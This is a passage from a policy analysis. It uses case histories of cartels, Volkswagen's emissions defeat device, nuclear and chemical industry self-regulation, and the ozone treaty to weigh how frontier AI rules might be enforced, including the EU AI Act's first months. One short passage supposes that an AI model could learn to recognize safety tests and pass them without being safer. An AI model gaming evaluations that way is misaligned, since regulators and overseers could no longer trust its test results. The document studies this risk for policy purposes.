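
Most of these figures are upper limits, because researchers observe only the cartels that authorities caught and miss the best-hidden ones. The method based on how long cartels last also counts every ending as a detection, although some cartels collapse from internal quarrels before authorities find them. The figures don't show what share of cartels authorities eventually catch. A constant 13% chance of detection each year would compound to about 62% over seven years, but the true yearly chance is probably lower.

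Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, borrowed a method from biologists, who mark the animals they trap and count how many turn up in later traps. He treated European companies caught in more than one cartel as recaptured animals and concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. This is an upper limit, since companies that have never been caught are probably harder to catch than repeat offenders.

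Enforcement can prevent substantial harm even when authorities detect only a small share of cartels. Davies and Ormosi estimate that detected cartels account for at most a sixth of the harm that cartels could do, and that deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as detection removes. They had to infer the harm from cartels that never formed, so their estimates depend heavily on assumptions, which they describe as cautious.

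Regulators that overestimate the chance of detection set fines too low. Peru's authority calculates a cartel's fine by dividing its illegal profit by the chance of detection, and guidelines from 2013 recommended assuming a chance between 41% and 60%. At an assumed 50%, the fine is twice the profit. If the true chance is 25%, which is Galano and García Oré's central estimate, the expected penalty is only half the profit, so the cartel is still profitable. A regulator of frontier AI could easily make the same mistake, because it would have no record of past violations from which to estimate the chance of detection.

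### Moving away from strict regulators

A company can also respond to enforcement by moving its work. Shimshack and Ward review American studies that found some movement between states. Companies placed less of their production in states with stricter environmental rules, and state spending on environmental programmes discouraged hazardous-waste plants from locating there. Steel mills that could expect heavy enforcement were more likely to close. California's safety inspections were not followed by job losses, which suggests that companies did not move work in response, but a single inspection costs a firm much less than years of strict regulation.

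Moves between American states are an imperfect guide to moves between countries, because language, politics and trade barriers make moving abroad harder. But a developer could shift a training run by renting computers abroad, which is easier than moving a paper mill. This would be a less effective way to escape the law if it applied to every model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it.

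### Conditions that AI regulators lack

The paper mills were unusually easy to regulate. Each had a numerical limit on its discharges, measured them and reported them every month, and the law required an inspection at least once a year. An inspector could take a water sample and compare it with the permit. No comparable number separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one. A regulator can check whether a developer ran a required test, but it is harder to tell whether the test would have revealed the danger.

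Workplace inspectors also enforced settled standards. In 2009, OSHA fined a Georgia poultry plant $73,275 for faults that included missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. The plant and the inspectors knew what a guardrail was for and how to install one. Safety practice for frontier models is much less settled, and a standard written for one generation may not suit the next. Companies could then reasonably dispute what the rule required, which would make penalties slower and less certain.

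With hundreds of mills, a drop in violations after a fine is unlikely to be a coincidence, and managers can learn roughly how strict a regulator is from their neighbours' experience. If one of three leading AI developers were fined, a change at the other two could have many causes. Injuries and excess discharges were also common enough to count, but a regulator can't wait for AI catastrophes to measure its success, because it would already have failed by the time one occurred.

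Finally, the mills had fairly little to gain from breaking the rules. Exceeding a discharge limit might save some treatment costs or allow a little more production, but it would not let a mill take over the paper industry. A modest fine, together with the embarrassment and the trouble with the regulator, could therefore outweigh the benefit.

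## Case history: carmakers and diesel emissions rules

Carmakers gain more than paper mills do from exceeding pollution limits, because cleaner exhaust costs money and can make a car less attractive to buyers. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), poisonous gases that also form smog. Governments limit how much NOx a new car may emit, but for years they tested cars mainly in laboratories, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds.

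### How Volkswagen passed the test

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter NOx limits were about to take effect. Selling "clean diesel" cars there was an important goal for management. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people in charge of the project realized that they could not design an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, so they decided to cheat. Engineers wrote software, which regulators call a defeat device, that detected the published test sequence and cut back the emissions controls when the car was not being tested. Cars that met the limits during the test emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx on the road.

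Prosecutors say managers passed up several chances to stop. Staff disagreed about the project at an early meeting, but the head of engine development approved it. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. They explained the software to two senior managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014, engineers improved the software's ability to detect tests by having it track the steering wheel's angle. The company installed this version in customers' cars and told the customers it would improve durability and emissions.

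Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, estimated what compliance would have cost carmakers in Europe. Many larger diesel cars there clean their exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. Manufacturers wanted each tank to last a year, so that drivers would not have to refill it between annual services. A smaller tank therefore meant less fluid per kilometre and more NOx. The average tank held 16 litres, about 13 fewer than the car needed to meet the limit on the road. Each extra litre of tank cost about €42, and the luggage space lost to a large enough tank was worth €231 to buyers. Together, the larger tank and the lost space would have cost a manufacturer nearly €800 per car. A manufacturer that complied when its rivals did not would have lost customers to them, which is the same problem that AI developers describe.

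### How outsiders exposed it

Researchers had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to test American diesel cars to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The resulting study exposed Volkswagen, although the researchers were not looking for fraud.

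Researchers at West Virginia University (2014), hired by the ICCT, fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres. They also tested two of the cars in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the American limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today (2015). CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* reports that the third car, a BMW X5, met the limit on average. So at least one diesel car could comply, though the X5 is large and expensive.

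Routine checks by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not revealed a problem. In spring 2014, the university presented results showing the discrepancy, and CARB and the EPA then questioned Volkswagen for about 18 months and tested the cars themselves. Volkswagen blamed innocent technical faults and announced a voluntary recall, but the regulators persisted, and on 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to CARB that the cars contained a defeat device.

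An earlier scandal had not deterred Volkswagen. In 1998, the same university helped expose similar devices in truck engines made by Caterpillar and Cummins, but Volkswagen started its own scheme eight years later. Volkswagen's managers may not have known about the truck case, or may have thought they could hide their software better.

### Fines and prison terms

Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties in the United States, in addition to settlements worth $15.7 billion over the cars and the environmental damage. The $20 billion total is about $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars involved. By July 2026, the company had paid more than €32 billion in penalties worldwide, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*.

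Even a one-in-ten chance of losing $34,000 per car is an expected loss of $3,400, which is probably more than the cheating was worth. Perhaps the managers thought detection was much less likely, or did not expect such large penalties. They may also have cared more about delivering the project than about losses shareholders might bear years later. In any of these cases, doubling the eventual penalty would probably not have stopped them.

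American courts also imprisoned two employees. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in the United States, was sentenced to seven years, and James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months and a $200,000 fine, according to DW's *VW exec receives seven-year prison sentence*. But Fortune (2017) reported that five of the eight people American prosecutors had charged were still at large.

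German criminal courts have been much slower. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers, sentencing the former head of diesel-engine development to four and a half years in prison and another engineer to two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences. All four appealed, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* reported in November 2026 that no decision was in sight. The court has provisionally halted the case against the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, because he is unfit to stand trial. He denies criminal responsibility. Another trial, originally against eleven people, now involves three, because prosecutors dropped the other cases in return for payments. Its hearings may last until the end of 2028, more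 than two decades after the engineers began work on the engine. Prison terms this uncertain and distant may do little to deter managers.

### Weaker enforcement in Europe

The European Union sets emissions limits, but its member states approve the cars and enforce the rules. Alé-Chilet and colleagues examined road measurements of 84 diesel models that used AdBlue and had passed the old laboratory test. On average, the models emitted three times the legal limit for NOx, and 74% of them exceeded it. Posada (2016) cites 13 years of roadside sensor readings in Zurich in which emissions from diesel cars did not fall as the standards tightened.

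Some governments had reasons not to enforce the rules against their carmakers. Carmaking provides 11% of German manufacturing jobs, and German politicians openly tried to delay and weaken European limits. A European Parliament inquiry found that member states had neglected their duty to monitor the ban on defeat devices. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened proceedings against several of them. Breton (2021), a member of the Commission, wrote that the Commission had closed some of these cases after the governments took remedial action. A country that hosts a leading AI developer could be just as reluctant to enforce international rules against it.

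In Europe, manufacturers could also dispute what the law prohibited. In July 2026, the High Court in London rejected most claims that Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan had used illegal devices, although it ruled against specific features in some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars. The judge said that a system was not illegal merely because it cleaned exhaust less effectively outside test conditions. A lawyer for the motorists responded that Britain was now the only significant place in Europe where manufacturers could freely sell such cars. If a law mainly requires passing a test, a company can defeat its purpose without clearly breaking it.

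The United States punished Volkswagen far more severely than Europe did, but US enforcement had not kept all other diesel cars within emissions limits. West Virginia University researchers measured emissions of up to 20 times the legal limit from Fiat Chrysler vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW Diesel Researchers Release FCA Test Results* (2017). The Justice Department accused Fiat Chrysler of using a defeat device, which the company denied.

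### What changed with road testing

Starting in 2017, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test and began measuring emissions on the road. The European Commission (2018) then updated the rules for checking cars already in use. In the United States, the settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed their excess emissions.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues compared BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen cars certified under the old European procedure with those certified under the new one. Average NOx emissions on the road fell from 2.8 times the limit to about 1.5 times. The three companies' cars used 8% less AdBlue relative to fuel than other manufacturers' cars under the old procedure, but more under the new one. Alé-Chilet and colleagues conclude that the three companies could have complied earlier but chose not to.

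It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new tests, because Volkswagen's penalties, the damage to diesel's reputation and an antitrust investigation of all three companies came at around the same time. Even after the improvement, the average car still exceeded the limit.

### An agreement to clean less

Engineers from BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had met regularly since the 1990s to discuss technology. Between June 2009 and October 2014, the three companies coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between AdBlue refills, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on it. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* notes that the Commission had never fined companies for an agreement that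 only limited technical development.

| Company | Reduction for reporting or cooperating | Fine paid |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | Full immunity, worth about €727 million | None |
| Volkswagen | 45% | €502 million |
| BMW | None | €373 million |

Daimler confessed only when the scheme was already in danger. Inspectors visited the companies in October 2017, and Alé-Chilet and colleagues write that Daimler and then Volkswagen came forward because documents from the American investigation were likely to reveal the agreement. This fits the theory behind leniency programmes.

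A carmaker that fits small tanks gains customers from rivals with large ones, so each of the three companies had reason to want its rivals to keep theirs large. Suppose a company would gain €500 million by shrinking its tanks alone, but only €300 million if its rivals did the same. It would agree to a joint reduction only if violating the rules together lowered its expected penalty by at least €200 million. Alé-Chilet and colleagues apply this reasoning to estimated car sales and profits. They find that coordination lowered the three companies' expected penalties by a minimum of between €69 million and €345 million, depending on what the companies would have done otherwise.

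A company that breaks a rule together with its rivals may face a smaller penalty, because customers may blame it less when everyone is guilty and governments may hesitate to punish a whole industry. A rival that is also breaking the rule has less reason to report it. Joint violation can also mislead a regulator that compares companies, because a small tank is not suspicious if every competitor has one. AI developers could exploit the same weakness by settling on equally superficial safety tests. Alé-Chilet and colleagues have suggested that American environmental laws could include fines for joint violations.

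How much pollution the agreement caused is disputed. The Commission had no indication that the companies had coordinated defeat devices, according to Reed Smith (2021), and it did not decide whether their cars met the emissions limits. The companies said they had never carried out the agreement, but the Commission could fine them for making it. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the agreement cost society between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion, mostly through pollution. Even the lowest estimate is well above the €875 million the companies paid. In one scenario, the whole industry would have complied without the agreement, while in another it would have broken the limits anyway.

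The ruling is a problem for AI developers that want to slow down together. Wolters Kluwer summarizes the law as allowing companies to cooperate "but not limit the full potential of any type of technology", and a pact to hold back AI capabilities would limit that potential. The Commission's letter to the carmakers suggests a safer kind of cooperation. The Commission did not object to jointly written minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company remained free to demand more. Developers might similarly agree on a minimum set of safety tests. However, the letter is not a formal decision, and it concerned exhaust systems.

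### Tests that can be recognized

Volkswagen's software worked because the test was predictable. An AI developer could also train a model to do well on a published safety test without making it safer in ordinary use. A model might even learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Varying the tests and keeping some secret would make both problems less likely, but the clearest evidence against Volkswagen came from measuring its cars on ordinary roads.

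Similar measurements are only partly possible for AI. Anyone with the right equipment can drive a car and sample its exhaust without the manufacturer's permission. Outsiders can query a model that a company has released, but they would need legal access or help from employees to examine one that it uses only internally.

The history of one industry cannot separate the effect of fines from the effect of better measurement, because American authorities had independent road tests, a stubborn regulator and severe penalties all at once. Researchers had measured high emissions on European roads too, but governments there had neglected to monitor compliance with the ban on defeat devices. The history also covers only companies that were caught. If another manufacturer decided against using a defeat device for fear of prosecution, the public record would probably not show it.

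## Case histories: agreements among rivals in nuclear power, chemicals and ozone protection

The German carmakers agreed to do less than they could, but other rivals have agreed to be more careful than each would be alone, as some AI companies tried to do in 2026. American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants, American chemical companies follow a shared code of conduct, and every country has joined a treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These agreements differ in who can detect a breach, who can punish it, and what a company or country loses by staying out.

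### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police their own plants. They believed that one accident could ruin every nuclear company, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), and Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan came close to having that industry-wide effect. It ended hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and led Germany to abandon nuclear power.

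INPO periodically sends teams of experienced operators to inspect every plant. It also accredits training programmes, analyzes mishaps and shares the lessons, and assists plants, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, said in 2026 that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

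INPO rates each plant and shows the ratings privately to its members' chief executives. The executives have to attend the meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about its coal plants. The ratings therefore reach the person who controls the safety budget, while a fine on the company may not. A low rating also embarrasses an executive in front of peers whose companies would suffer from an accident at the plant.

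Staying out of INPO would be expensive. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident at any one reactor. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho describes a looser link, in which insurers refer to INPO's best practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Either way, insurers can learn something about how careful a plant is, which Shavell thought necessary for compulsory insurance to work well.

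INPO can also turn to the NRC if an operator ignores it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry that draws on Rees's work for comparison, reports that INPO has done so twice. In one of those cases, the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Claims Journal instead credits INPO's success to the chief executives' involvement and the private reviews, and plays down federal authority and costly penalties. But the threat of going to the NRC could still have mattered even though INPO rarely did so, because operators who feared being reported had a reason to fix problems first.

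Camacho writes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but serious accidents are so rare that this is limited evidence of INPO's effect. If each reactor had a 1-in-5,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have about a 40% chance of going 47 years without one. Unexpected shutdowns are common enough to count, and MIT researchers estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had reduced them. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive, so some of the extra care probably paid for itself.

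The main reason to doubt that AI companies could copy INPO is that its founders hardly competed with each other. A utility in Michigan did not lose customers to one in Georgia, so it could share safety lessons without giving up an advantage. King and Lenox cite this weak competition as one difference between the nuclear and chemical industries. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its models might reveal the methods behind its lead.

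INPO is now having trouble recruiting companies that do compete. By April 2026, only one of the nine start-ups in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others may join once they have more for INPO to inspect. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. If that culture depends partly on fear of the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken it.

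### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Barnett and King call this a pooled risk, because one company's error can harm all the others. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

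Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target and could meet the requirement by using less office paper. Members graded themselves each year and sent in the results with the chief executive's signature. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but by 2000 it had never done so. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this restraint, because it often limits how an industry association can penalize members.

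King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file, covering 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous substances. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Companies whose plants emitted more than this were more likely to join the programme.

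After joining, members improved no faster than other companies, and in some of the calculations they improved more slowly. This gap disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method could only detect an effect from the few companies that joined or left during the study. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

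Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. The programme may have helped indirectly by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it. But it may also have been a "smoke screen" that made careless members look as respectable as careful ones. King and Lenox also could not rule out that members looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more fully.

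The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research that found fewer accidents among members than non-members between 1988 and 2001. The paper's own analysis of 1995 to 2010 found no significant difference, perhaps because other companies had caught up. A code without penalties could plausibly do more to prevent explosions than pollution, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. Such a code might similarly do more to prevent the theft of AI developers' models than harm to outsiders.

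Members that graded themselves could overstate their compliance. In 1998, campaigners asked members' plants for information that the programme required them to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it. From 2005, the association required every member to hire an independent auditor, complete its first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants. Both studies compared members before and after the change with companies outside the programme, so an industry-wide trend would not explain the results.

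The auditors were probably checking the wrong thing. According to an earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues (2013), they verified that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but certification did not require any particular level of emissions. By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the activities that Responsible Care required, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for an auditor to improve. These studies therefore provide little evidence about audits that measure results, but they do suggest that certifying an AI developer's safety procedures might not make its models safer.

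### Countries that gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A country that stopped making CFCs on its own would bear the whole cost and receive a small part of the benefit. In the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries promised to phase out CFCs together.

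The treaty penalizes countries for staying out. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 exports to them, according to UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's text on trade. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and stop importing these from non-members, unless they objected to the list. They must also discourage the export of technology for making CFCs to non-members. Members can exempt a non-member from the trade bans if they agree that it is obeying the treaty's limits.

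Bans on trade with non-members become more effective as more countries join the treaty. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country $30 million, while staying out costs it $1 million in lost trade for each country that has joined. The country does better by joining only once the treaty has more than 30 members. After enough large markets have joined, the rest have a selfish reason to follow. The bans also discouraged CFC manufacturers from moving to countries outside the treaty. Negotiators later disagreed about which purpose mattered more, according to Brack, who has studied the treaty's trade rules.

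Poorer countries had less money for new equipment and had done less to cause the problem. The treaty therefore gave them an extra 10 to 15 years to comply, and richer countries paid into a Multilateral Fund that helped factories in poorer countries convert (Yang, 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). China has received more from this fund than any other country. The fund also gave donors some leverage, because they could threaten to withhold money if a recipient cheated.

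Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol easier to obey. Factories could make nearly the same refrigerators and foam with other gases, so consumers gave up nothing important. According to their own reports, industrialized countries had phased out CFCs by the mid-1990s and developing countries by 2010.

### How scientists caught a hidden breach

From 2013, the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell more slowly than it should have. CFC-11 is a gas used to make foam, and old foam and refrigerators still leak it. Those leaks should have been shrinking, since governments had reported almost no new production since 2006. In May 2018, scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and European universities published evidence that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. NOAA later called this the "first known substantive violation" of the Montreal Protocol.

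Two networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. Scientists know roughly how fast the gas breaks down, so they can use the measured concentrations to estimate how much was emitted. When stations in eastern Asia detected polluted air, scientists traced the wind back to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. In the same air, levels of the main ingredient of CFC-11 and of a gas that factories usually make alongside CFC-11 rose and fell roughly in step with CFC-11 itself, which pointed to new production and not just leaks from old foam.

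NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives these estimates of average yearly emissions, in thousands of tonnes.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the breach | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017, during the breach | 70 | 15 |
| 2019, after the crackdown | 52 | 5 |

In the middle row, the world figure includes 2018. Each world figure could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the worldwide fall by 2019, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Scientists could not locate the rest of the fall because there are too few measuring stations.

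Atmospheric measurements could identify a region but not a company, so the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, sent undercover investigators to talk to Chinese foam makers. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) reported evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11. According to Yang, the group's explanation was that companies had switched back because legal alternatives had become more expensive as China phased out the usual substitute and tightened its building standards. Traders told the investigators that CFC-11 was cheaper and worked better. Compliance had therefore depended partly on a price difference that could change.

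China at first attacked the report as "baseless accusations". But other governments demanded answers, and Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep financing the fund at the same level if recipients were still making CFCs. Between August and October 2018, Chinese authorities inspected 1,172 companies and found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them. By November, China had admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak". It ran a second inspection campaign in 2019 and gave inspectors portable detectors.

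The punishments were mild. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases* describes a company that had used 850 tonnes of CFC-11 over three years. The authorities fined it 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and confiscated 1.4 million yuan of profit, and a court sentenced one employee to ten months in prison. If the confiscated profit was the company's entire gain, the fine and confiscation would deter a similar company only if its chance of being punished was above two in three. The prison sentence and the greater risk of inspection probably deterred other companies more than the fine did.

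It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the crackdown. Measurements suggest that production in eastern China fell during 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have come before the August inspections. The authorities had found only three illegal factories, according to Cooling Post, a refrigeration industry news site. Those factories were far too small to have made the estimated 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. The other producers may have shut down for fear of being found, which would be a success for general deterrence, but nobody has identified them.

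The breach lasted about five years before scientists published their findings, and foam made in that time will keep leaking CFC-11. The harm to the ozone layer is probably small if emissions stay low. A five-year delay would be much worse for a pact to slow down AI, because a cheating developer could build several generations of models in that time. Training a model also releases no gas that distant stations could measure. The closest equivalents are chip purchases and heavy electricity use, which don't show what the computers are doing.

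### Conditions for holding back together

Responsible Care's members shared a bad reputation and gained from belonging, which should have helped the program, but a company received most of that gain whether or not it reduced its pollution. INPO tied benefits more closely to conduct through plant ratings, and the Montreal Protocol did so through access to trade. AI companies could do the same by making a benefit such as insurance or government contracts depend on inspection results.

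King and Lenox suggest that an industry may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies and impose penalties. The nuclear case supports them, although INPO's members also competed little and could save money by running their plants more reliably. Governments had to enforce the ozone treaty against their own companies, and China did so seriously only after foreign scientists had exposed the problem. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because researchers measured success differently in each.

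AI developers are few, and an accident at one could bring stricter rules for all of them. But their greatest disadvantage in reaching an agreement may be the lack of a cheap alternative to what they would give up. A foam maker could stop using CFC-11 and still sell foam, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell.

| Condition | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Chemical companies (Responsible Care) | Countries (Montreal Protocol) |
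|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes | No, 130 to 160 companies in the 1990s | No, every country |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Weak, but all share the ozone layer |
| Visible breaches | Yes, to INPO's inspectors | Partly, since emissions were public but members graded their own compliance until 2005 | Yes, after a delay of years |
| Outside enforcer | The NRC, with pressure from insurers | None for the code itself | National governments, under pressure from other members |
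| Cheap alternatives | Partly, since safer plants also shut down less often | Varied from plant to plant | Yes, until substitutes became dearer in China |
| Gains from joining | Easier access to insurance and shared expertise | A better image, even without improvement | Trade with members, and payments to poorer countries |
| Outcome | Probably safer plants, though the size of the effect is unknown | No measurable cut in pollution, possibly fewer accidents early on | CFCs almost eliminated, with one large known breach |

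## The European Union's AI Act in its first months of enforcement

INPO and the ozone treaty both relied on governments that could punish a company directly. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission that power over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. By early December, the Commission had asked many questions but had not fined anyone.

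### What developers must do

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies often build products on it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

Providers have heavier duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, these providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the computers that hold it. Such harms include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

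These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Companies with models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A Code of Practice gives more detail, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways.

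Much of the system also relies on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers urged the EU to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. Chemical companies that graded themselves under the Responsible Care program cut pollution no faster than others, which supports their case.

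### From questions to orders

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models. It can start by demanding documents and information. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The next step is to evaluate the model, which the Commission may do when a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The company must then give officials or outside experts access to the model. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how this access works and gives companies the right to respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings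 Implementing Act*.

The Commission can then tell a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a company that refuses one can be fined. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, said it would restrict a model's availability only "in extreme cases".

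JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the Commission generally cannot inspect a provider's premises or interview its staff under the Act, although it can under the EU's laws on large online platforms. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could partly make up for the lack of these powers, but an engineer in California may doubt that it would protect their career.

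The office's size is another constraint. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its new powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The largest possible fine

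The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For companies growing as fast as frontier developers, the preceding year's turnover is much lower than the current year's.

If OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, the largest fine the Commission could impose in 2026 would be about $390 million. OpenAI takes in that much in less than four days at its current rate of over $40 billion a year. If the preceding year's revenue were $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. A slow investigation could therefore raise the maximum, though delay also makes a fine of any given size less of a deterrent.

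If OpenAI saw a one-in-four chance of a $390 million fine, its expected penalty would be $98 million, too little to deter the early release worth $500 million in the earlier example. Lawfare puts the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion, because the 3% applies to revenue from all of Alphabet's businesses. Google could therefore be fined more than 20 times as much as OpenAI, even if their models were equally dangerous.

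### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Early reports differed on who had received which questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that questions about copyright had gone to more than 30 companies, and questions about security only to some developers of the most advanced models.

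Virkkunen's account probably explains the difference, with the total of more than 30 covering both kinds of request. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission confirmed that total on 1 September but did not name the companies or say how many had received security questions. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

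The Commission's security questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with their recommendations, and how companies monitor a model after release. It sent copyright questions to developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal inquiries.

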